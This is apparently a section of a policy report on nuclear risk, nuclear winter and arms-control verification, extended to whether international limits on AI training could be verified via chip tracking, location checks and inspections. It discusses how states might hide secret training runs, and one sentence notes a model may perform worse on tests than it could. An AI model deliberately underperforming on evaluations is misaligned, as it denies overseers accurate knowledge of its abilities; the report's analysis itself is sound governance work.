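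Cutting arsenals does not remove the causes of most of these incidents. The American stockpile had fallen by half by the time of the Norwegian rocket alarm, yet an undelivered message could still lead Russia's president to consider nuclear retaliation. Better warning systems, and missiles that leaders do not have to launch within minutes, would address that danger more directly.

### What experts estimate

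In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security experts to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20 per cent, and answers ranged from 0 to 100. Scouras notes that the survey did not record the experts' assumptions or reasoning, and that few people are expert in everything the question covers.

The Project for Study of the 21st Century, or PS21 (2015), asked 50 national security experts how likely they thought a war that would kill more people than the Second World War was. Their overall estimate was 6.8 per cent over 20 years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, estimated catastrophic risks.

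In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, instead based his estimate on past crises and on how long the world has gone without a nuclear war. Ruhl reports that Hellman put the risk at roughly 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

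| Estimate | Event | Probability | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Any nuclear war | n/a | 1% |
| PS21, 2015 | War deadlier than the Second World War within 20 years | 6.8% | 0.35% |
| Tournament, 2022: experts | War that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
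| Williams and colleagues: experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues: superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences between the questions, since a war that kills a tenth of humanity is less likely than the use of a single weapon. But experts and superforecasters also differed by a factor of five on the same question. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody yet knows whether their skill carries over to rare catastrophes.

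All these yearly figures are below 3.6 per cent, so the record since 1945 cannot refute any of them. It can count against higher forecasts. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of no such attack in the next 19 years was about 1.4 per cent.

Sixty per cent of the experts in the PS21 poll thought the risk of nuclear war had grown over the previous ten years, even though the world's stockpile had shrunk in that time. They might have been wrong, but they clearly did not judge the danger by the number of warheads, which bears directly on the third premise.

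Williams and colleagues also asked what would change the risk. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and gave such an invasion a 25 per cent chance by 2030. Summits between rival powers did not change the median forecast, which is a reason not to expect too much from Shenzhen. More surprisingly, the median forecast also did not change if submarines became easier to find, although in deterrence theory that would threaten the safest part of each side's retaliatory force. Either the danger is smaller than the theory implies or the respondents underestimated it, and the survey results cannot show which.

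### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Knowing what kept the peace would help to show whether cutting warheads made nuclear war less likely. Deterrence is the usual explanation, and Freedman's example of India and Pakistan in 2002 gives it some support. Much weaker support comes from a well-known graph, a version of which appears in the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy. That version seems to show that wars have killed a smaller share of humanity since 1945 than at any time since 1600. Scouras reports that researchers could not reproduce the graph, which combined incompatible databases and grouped deaths into periods of different lengths. In their corrected version, the share of people killed each year since the Second World War is similar to that in many earlier periods, and quiet spells typically follow major wars.

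Much of the peace could also be due to chance. If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random, once a century on average, the chance of an 81-year gap would be about 44 per cent. Even at an average of one every 50 years, it would be about 20 per cent. Ruhl likewise concludes that the long peace would not be statistically surprising if the underlying chance of war had never changed.

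A different explanation is the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is especially wrong. The best evidence for it comes from wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using their own. Fear of nuclear retaliation by those enemies cannot explain this restraint. Moral revulsion might, but so might worry about how the other superpower would respond, or a lack of suitable targets.

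Scouras cites research by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald that describes the taboo as increasingly fragile. He notes that little research supports the common assumption that the taboo would not survive another nuclear attack. If other governments punished the attacker severely, the taboo might even become stronger.

Our World in Data lists trade, democracy, diplomacy and a decline in the glorification of war among the likely causes of peace in many regions. Trade and democracy are plausible causes of peace in western Europe, but they do not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other directly, because the two countries traded little and the Soviet Union was a dictatorship.

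If deterrence kept the peace, governments can safely scrap only the warheads they do not need for retaliation. If the taboo against using nuclear weapons did, the size of the arsenals may hardly matter. If the world was mostly lucky, much of the danger may remain. None of these explanations implies that removing surplus warheads would by itself make war much less likely.

### How much damage a nuclear war could do today

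The main dispute about damage is over nuclear winter. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, cool the surface and reduce rainfall. Crops would fail in countries far from the war. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, expect famine to kill far more people than the explosions.

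Two of the three worked on a 2022 study that combined climate simulations with models of crops, fishing and livestock. It produced these estimates:

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
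| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Every case except the largest represents a war between India and Pakistan. The largest is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, with attacks on China as well. Robock and colleagues now put the famine deaths in that case at about 6 billion. The geophysics magazine Eos reports that with 150 million tonnes of soot, temperatures would fall by nearly 10°C within two or three years, sunlight at the surface by about 75 per cent, and rain and snow by 58 per cent.

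The soot would also heat the stratosphere and damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes simulations in which 5 million tonnes of soot destroys about 40 per cent of the world's ozone and 150 million tonnes destroys up to 75 per cent.

Some scenarios involve more weapons than governments are likely to use. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, so they could not fire 500. The largest scenario involves 4,400 warheads, more than all nine nuclear states now have deployed. Those states could load others from storage, but it is hard to imagine them aiming all 4,400 at cities.

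The death tolls also depend on what people do after the war. The famine figures assume that international trade in food stops. If survivors shared all food equally, wasted none and ate the crops now fed to animals, the same models show enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war. The models also leave out radioactive fallout, extra ultraviolet radiation, and the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order, all of which would make things worse.

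### The dispute over nuclear winter

Critics doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the same war as Robock's group, between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. 80,000 Hours puts the cooling in their simulations at no more than 0.5°C, compared with 1 to 2°C in the Robock group's.

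A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), helps to explain the difference. Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory varied the amount of fuel that burned in each simulated fire. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms, and 100 firestorms at once, it reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Robock and colleagues cite this study as similar to their own, but its results agree with theirs only if cities contain plenty of fuel and burn fiercely.

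Both camps have interests at stake, though this doesn't show that either side's physics is wrong. Reisner's team works at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and the US Departments of Energy and Defense paid for its study. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that scientists at weapons laboratories have usually played down nuclear winter, while those at universities have usually taken it seriously. On the other side, Robock and some of his colleagues support disarmament, and Robock or his frequent co-author Brian Toon worked on six of the nine papers that 80,000 Hours could find on how much cooling to expect.

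More independent research has begun to appear. Researchers at the University of Exeter reported in 2026 that even a small nuclear war on the Russia-Ukraine border could disrupt the climate for years.

Congress asked for a neutral assessment, and in June 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The report recommends that researchers model wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and one with a single warhead. Its committee ran no simulations of its own and did not estimate how much cooling or how many deaths each war would cause. It judged the effects of the fires and people's responses especially uncertain.

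The committee also criticised older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than now exist. Some assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, whereas about half is more likely. As Ross notes, scientists largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but they do not agree on how much would get there. A United Nations panel will report on the subject in 2027.

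The arsenals left after an 85 per cent cut in warheads could still cause a global catastrophe, even if the critics are right. In the model with 250 warheads of 50 kilotons, 97 million people die directly, more than in the Second World War. Those warheads are less than 3 per cent of the world's usable stockpile. If Robock's group is right, the same war would also leave 1.4 billion people without food.

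Our World in Data says it is unclear whether humanity could survive a full-scale nuclear war, but most of the relevant specialists are less worried about extinction. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the modern nuclear winter simulations, estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would kill everyone. Food would probably still grow in parts of the southern hemisphere, including Australia and New Zealand.

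Estimates that also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent dictatorship after the war are mostly guesswork. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent over a century, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 0.01 per cent. Nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk, but on most estimates the existential risk is small.

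### What the cuts did to the risk

Cutting arsenals can reduce accidents. In January 1961 two nuclear bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. An 85 per cent cut in warheads does not necessarily cut the risk of an accident by 85 per cent, because a bomb on an aircraft is more dangerous than one in a storage bunker. Withdrawing thousands of short-range weapons from army units and ships in the early 1990s therefore probably improved safety more than later dismantling warheads that were already in storage.

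Cutting too far can also raise the risk of war. Schelling showed that a small, exposed force can tempt a rival to strike first. Scouras adds that deterrence depends on the number of warheads that would reach their targets after such a strike, and these may be only a small part of the arsenal.

A country with 1,000 warheads might keep 400 in storage and deploy 600, of which 300 would survive a surprise attack. If 80 per cent of those 300 work and get past the enemy's defences, 240 hit their targets. Scrapping the 400 stored warheads would not change that number, but scrapping only 100 of the 300 that would have survived would reduce it to 160.

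Strategists also disagree about how many warheads need to reach their targets. In the 1960s Robert McNamara wanted enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Advocates of "minimum deterrence" think an arsenal of a few hundred is enough, and China, France and Britain have long relied on something like it.

Nuclear winter complicates the argument, because a country that burned its enemy's cities might starve its own people even if the enemy never fired back. Robock and others call this "self-assured destruction". It would make a first strike irrational even against a country with a small arsenal, but only if leaders believed it would happen. The Pentagon does not account for nuclear winter in its planning.

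Scouras warns that smaller arsenals might make war more likely, but nobody can measure whether they do. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people and has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, an average of 10 million deaths a year. Cuts that halved the death toll would save lives on average unless they also raised the yearly chance of war above 1 per cent. Such a rise would be hard to detect from history, because the chance of 40 years without a nuclear war is 82 per cent at the lower risk and 67 per cent at the higher one.

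Ruhl fears that abolishing nuclear weapons entirely might also lead governments to replace them with biological weapons, which can spread far beyond their target and may be more dangerous to humanity as a whole. The United States, Britain and France all lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear forces grew, which suggests that the two can serve a similar purpose. This worry is about abolition and does not apply to the cuts that governments have made.

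Those cuts were probably safe. The United States and Russia each still have thousands of warheads, including many on submarines, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. The third premise's claim about damage is therefore probably true, even if the remaining arsenals could kill billions.

The part about the chance of war is doubtful. War between Washington and Moscow probably became less likely around 1990, but the end of their rivalry could have caused both that change and most of the cuts. The Doomsday Clock, on which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close it thinks the world is to disaster, moved to its safest setting in 1991. Scouras regards the clock as a rough guide to the political climate rather than a measurement of risk. It moved to a safer setting in the years around the Cuban missile crisis, and it reached its safest in the same year as the coup attempt against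 Gorbachev.

If the chance of war fell because relations improved, it can rise again when they get worse, however few warheads there are. Relations have got much worse since Russia invaded Ukraine, while the stockpile has grown by only a few per cent since 2017.

Governments could also make war less likely without dismantling weapons. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by about 25 per cent. They thought the risk would fall by 20 per cent if every nuclear state reviewed its forces for ways that a weapon might go off by accident or mistake. But the median expert gave each measure only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. If someone spent $500 million on promoting them, the chance would rise to 25 per cent for the network and 30 per cent for the reviews.

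## Whether limits on AI could be verified

The fourth premise in the optimists' argument is that AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that matter for controlling it. Verification is a good test of that premise, because a government that limits its own AI programme will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Nuclear inspectors could count missiles, bombers and uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the specialised chips used to train and run the largest models.

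### How inspectors checked nuclear limits

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their first arms limits, agreed in 1972. That is one reason the limits applied to launchers rather than warheads. A missile silo is visible from space, but a warhead is small enough to store in any guarded building, and a photograph of a closed missile does not show how many warheads are inside. Later agreements protected this surveillance by forbidding either side to jam satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets.

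Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, each government also reported the number, type and location of its restricted weapons, and the other sent inspectors to check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that such reports are useful even if the government is lying. If Russia reported only a national total of missiles, inspectors would need to find many of its bases to prove the figure false, but if it reported a total for each base, one visit might be enough.

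Most of the inspectors' work was simple. They counted missiles, measured them with tape measures and read their serial numbers, which made it harder to swap one missile for another. At a few missile factories, monitors from the other country lived beside the plant and checked anything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Harder cases needed special equipment. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

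IAEA inspectors compare each country's declared nuclear material with what they find, sometimes by tipping a can to test its weight. They also wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for unexplained particles of nuclear material. Paperwork can also expose a lie. Syria told the agency it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the agency thought was very likely a secret reactor.

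These methods worked badly when cheating happened where inspectors were not looking. Iraq came close to building a bomb before 1991 despite regular inspections, because the IAEA concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that inspections of AI chips should likewise be only one part of a wider system.

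The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Photographs of the buildings proved little because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and AI data centres pose a similar difficulty.

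Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear agreement. That is encouraging, but there have been only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any that went undetected would not be counted. Detection is also of limited use without enforcement. The United States detected Russia's banned cruise missile, but Russia kept the missile and the INF Treaty collapsed.

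### What chips have in common with uranium

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA concentrates on tracking those materials. Many researchers hope to verify limits on AI by tracking advanced chips in the same way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the advanced logic, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory.
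2. Developers need chips in bulk. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them working together for weeks or months, so a few missing chips do little harm.
3. That many chips take up space. They need a building, heavy cabling and a large cooling system.
4. They also use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts.

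If all four steps hold, inspectors who know where the chips are also know where anyone could train a dangerous model.

The comparison between chips and uranium is weak in several ways. Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation and leave no traces, and a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as it did before. Uranium fuel for most power stations needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which takes time and equipment that inspectors can look for. Chips need no such conversion, so a data centre could run a customer-service chatbot and then train a prohibited model on the same day.

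AI chips are also very widely used by civilians. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers using public sources traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify many of these owners, but that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

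Inspectors would also have to keep lowering the number of chips they treat as significant, because better chips and training methods reduce the number needed to reach a given level of AI ability. Physics, by contrast, sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. And although every bomb needs its own uranium, a developer can copy a trained model's weights without using any of the chips that trained it.

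### From Baker's study to six layers of verification

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear negotiators had already solved. The superpowers had told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which set a precedent for governments that might not want to reveal where their data centres were. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear inspections.

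Verifying limits on AI would take substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would also have to set up a partial system early, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

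Baker's conclusion therefore depended on technology that did not yet exist. The study drew on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that chips regularly save snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check whether the snapshots matched the training its developer had declared.

Two reports in July 2025 worked out much more of the detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and they must also make sure that nobody has hidden others. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification:

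- Security features inside the chips would keep a protected record of what the chips had done.
- Taps on the network cables would intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure quantities such as power use. Trusted computers would rerun parts of the declared work, and inspectors would check that it accounted for all the computing the sensors implied.
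- Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who reported violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.
- National intelligence agencies would use spies, hacking and intercepted messages.

Verification methods that rely on people need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around chip features, taps and sensors until researchers substantially improve them.

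They describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But a secret data centre on a military base would have no taps or sensors, and a small, carefully chosen staff would make both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to work. The chance of missing a violation could therefore be far higher.

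States cannot yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The report reaches this conclusion despite deliberately making pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

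The difficulty is that a government would have to prove what its computers had done without showing a rival its code, data or models. Harack and colleagues suggest a procedure like this:

1. While a data centre works, its chips or network equipment produce a "commitment" for each piece of data, which is a short code calculated from it. Nobody can work out the data from the code, and any change to the data would give a different code.
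2. The other government receives the commitments but not the data.
3. The owner later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Both governments learn the result, and the data stay secret.

The mathematics behind commitments is well established, but the neutral data centre is still a proposal. Each government would also have to trust the equipment that produces the commitments. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices made with older technology, which rivals could build together. They think these devices might take as little as several months to design and install, while new features inside chips would take years to spread.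 The estimate of several months seems optimistic, since they also acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and time of large-scale use.

### What exists and what is only proposed

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways to monitor and control chips, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines these ratings with more recent evidence.

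| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Ready to use | Slow, and owners can stage what inspectors see |
| Satellite searches for data centres | In use | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use for other treaties | Depends on who knows and who talks |
| Location checks by signal delay | Early commercial use | Chips must be running and connected |
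| Software that recognises AI training | Works in cooperative tests | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Protected records inside chips | On sale for data security, not ready for treaties | Rivals may not trust the chip |
| Taps and sensors that check declared work | In design | Researchers have not solved the analysis |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Designs only | Would take years to develop and spread |
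| Training runs that need several governments' digital approval | Idea only | One government could block another's work |

Methods for verifying a chip's location have advanced fastest. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have made a rudimentary version work on H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

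Internet traffic is slower than light and its speed varies, so a landmark has to accept fairly slow replies from honest owners. A smuggler with a fast private cable could exploit that allowance to make a distant chip seem close. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, which would make reply times more consistent. In simulations, nearly all reply times fell within a range of 2.6 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the range for ordinary 5G. The simulated network had no other traffic, so reply times on a real one might vary more.

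The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

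Nvidia has since begun to impose checks itself. On 30 November 2026 it said that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays along with other data from the servers. This is much better evidence than a simulation, though the software covers a small share of the world's AI chips. A treaty with China also could not leave an American company in charge of the checks, as this system does.

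A location check also doesn't work on a chip that is in a crate or disconnected from the network. Inspectors would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit, and visits can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. They also suggest choosing chips at random and giving owners a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy.

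Inspecting by remote video would be cheaper than visiting, but a country or company that was cheating might now replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Inspectors could make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected on camera.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. Software can identify AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity, and in one set of tests it was 95 per cent accurate across ten kinds of model. If it misclassified 5 per cent of every kind of work, and 10 out of 1,000 jobs were AI training, it would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others, so most alarms would be false. There might be many more errors if a government disguised its work, and researchers have not systematically tested for this.

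The nuclear verification methods easiest to copy are also among the least powerful. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec considers a public database of news, patents and shipping records highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be much more informative, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

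### Finding a secret training run

A government might try to train a prohibited model secretly in 100 days, using H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The draft's figures imply that an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Chips spend some time waiting for data, so this calculation assumes that each achieves 40 per cent of that rate.

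- There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million, or about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs 10²⁵ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹), or about 2,900 chips.
- At 1.3 kilowatts each, those chips draw about 3.8 megawatts.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | A few shipping containers |
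| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | An ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | A huge site with its own cooling plant and power lines |

Only the largest of these would be easy to spot from space. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size usually has large cooling towers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

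Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But nobody in the test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Electricity records would not necessarily expose it, because the state could generate its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 100 megawatts.

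The government could also spread the 10²⁵ FLOP run over a year, which would require only about 800 chips and 1 megawatt. It might not have to smuggle any chips from a factory either, because about a million may be unaccounted for today. If a single government could gather them, they would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

An inspector inside a data center would see racks of chips, the cables joining them, and meters showing heavy use day and night, but permitted AI work could look much the same. To identify a banned run, the inspector would need a reliable record of the code and data, or an employee willing to talk.

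A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP could even take place inside a declared data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so the run would take up about 3 per cent of that total. To detect it, inspectors would have to estimate the computing the declared jobs needed to within less than 3 per cent. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

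### How better methods hide the evidence

If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as MIRI estimates, the secret run will need only one eighty-first as much computing in four years as it would today. The table shows the chips and power it would take to match the models from the earlier example, again using H100s for 100 days.

| Computing needed today (FLOP) | H100s needed in four years | Power in four years |
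|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 | 5 kW |
| 10²⁵ | 36 | 46 kW |
| 10²⁷ | 3,600 | 4.6 MW |

A model that would now require a 380-megawatt site could then be trained at one too small to recognise in satellite images. Newer chips would reduce the power needed further, since their performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, but a secret site might have to use old chips if inspectors were tracking all the new ones.

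If a treaty's threshold stayed at 10²⁵, developers could legally train increasingly capable models every year. Lowering it would keep those models illegal, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They think tracking new chips and supervising declared data centres would remain feasible for longer.

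The result depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed fell by only a third a year, the largest run would still take about 57,000 H100s and 74 megawatts after four years, and satellites could probably find it. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training partly for this reason.

Developers are also learning to train models on computers that are far apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but if the method works for larger ones, a government could divide the 2,900 chips among 29 shipping containers in different places.

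Verification technology may not arrive in time. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop meters that count a chip's calculations, and it would take about four more years for enough chips to have them. Over that period of at least five and a half years, the computing needed for a given ability would fall more than 400-fold at the rate MIRI gives.

### What chip tracking would miss

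Even if inspectors knew the location of every specialised AI chip and checked every large training run, developers could improve models in other ways. They could train an existing model a little further, use a large model to train a smaller one, or enlarge a model after training. They could also get better answers by running a finished model for longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes all of these as loopholes in rules based on training computation.

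The chips in gaming computers are another gap. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty could include them, but inspectors would then have to account for a product sold to households.

Limits on AI in weapons would be even harder to verify. A drone or missile can run a small AI model on its own chip, away from any data centre, and its owner could change the software after an inspection. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, states would have only a limited ability to verify detailed rules for such weapons. Armed forces would also be reluctant to let a rival inspect their weapons.

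Even perfect records of training would not show whether a model was dangerous, because AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector that could identify a banned missile. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers' methods for understanding what happens inside models do not yet give answers all experts would accept. Behavioural tests are also imperfect, because a model may perform worse in a test than it could. Inspectors might prove that a developer had trained a model with only 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MIRI's limit, and still not know whether it was safe.

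## Whether rival states would agree to limit AI

Better inspection methods will help only if governments want an agreement, and rivals have seldom agreed to limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman find this as puzzling as war in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). An arms race is expensive for both sides, and they could often negotiate the same balance of power without that expense.

### The cost of letting inspectors in

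Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why rival states rarely agree to limit arms, because a government could end that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. But inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

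A simplified version of their model shows how much detection it can take to deter cheating. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government, which loses that value if its rival catches it cheating or if its secret programme succeeds, since success would reveal the cheating. The programme costs 1 a year, and success would be worth 30. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year, cheating brings an expected yearly gain of 0.1 × 30 − 1, or 2, before counting the risk to the agreement. To deter cheating, the yearly chance of losing the agreement must therefore be at least 20 per cent. Success accounts for 10 percentage points of that, so inspectors can supply the other 10 by catching only about 11 per cent of the programmes that have not succeeded that year.

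If a banned weapons programme has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding each year, cheating has an expected payoff of 8, and inspectors must catch about 71 per cent of violations to deter it. The faster a state could build the weapon, the more closely its rival must watch. If inspections that thorough would also expose the state to attack, no agreement is possible.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. A cheater's rival would find out at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty. The enormous stakes of superintelligence therefore do not rule out a treaty by themselves, but inspectors would have to notice violations almost immediately and learn very little else.

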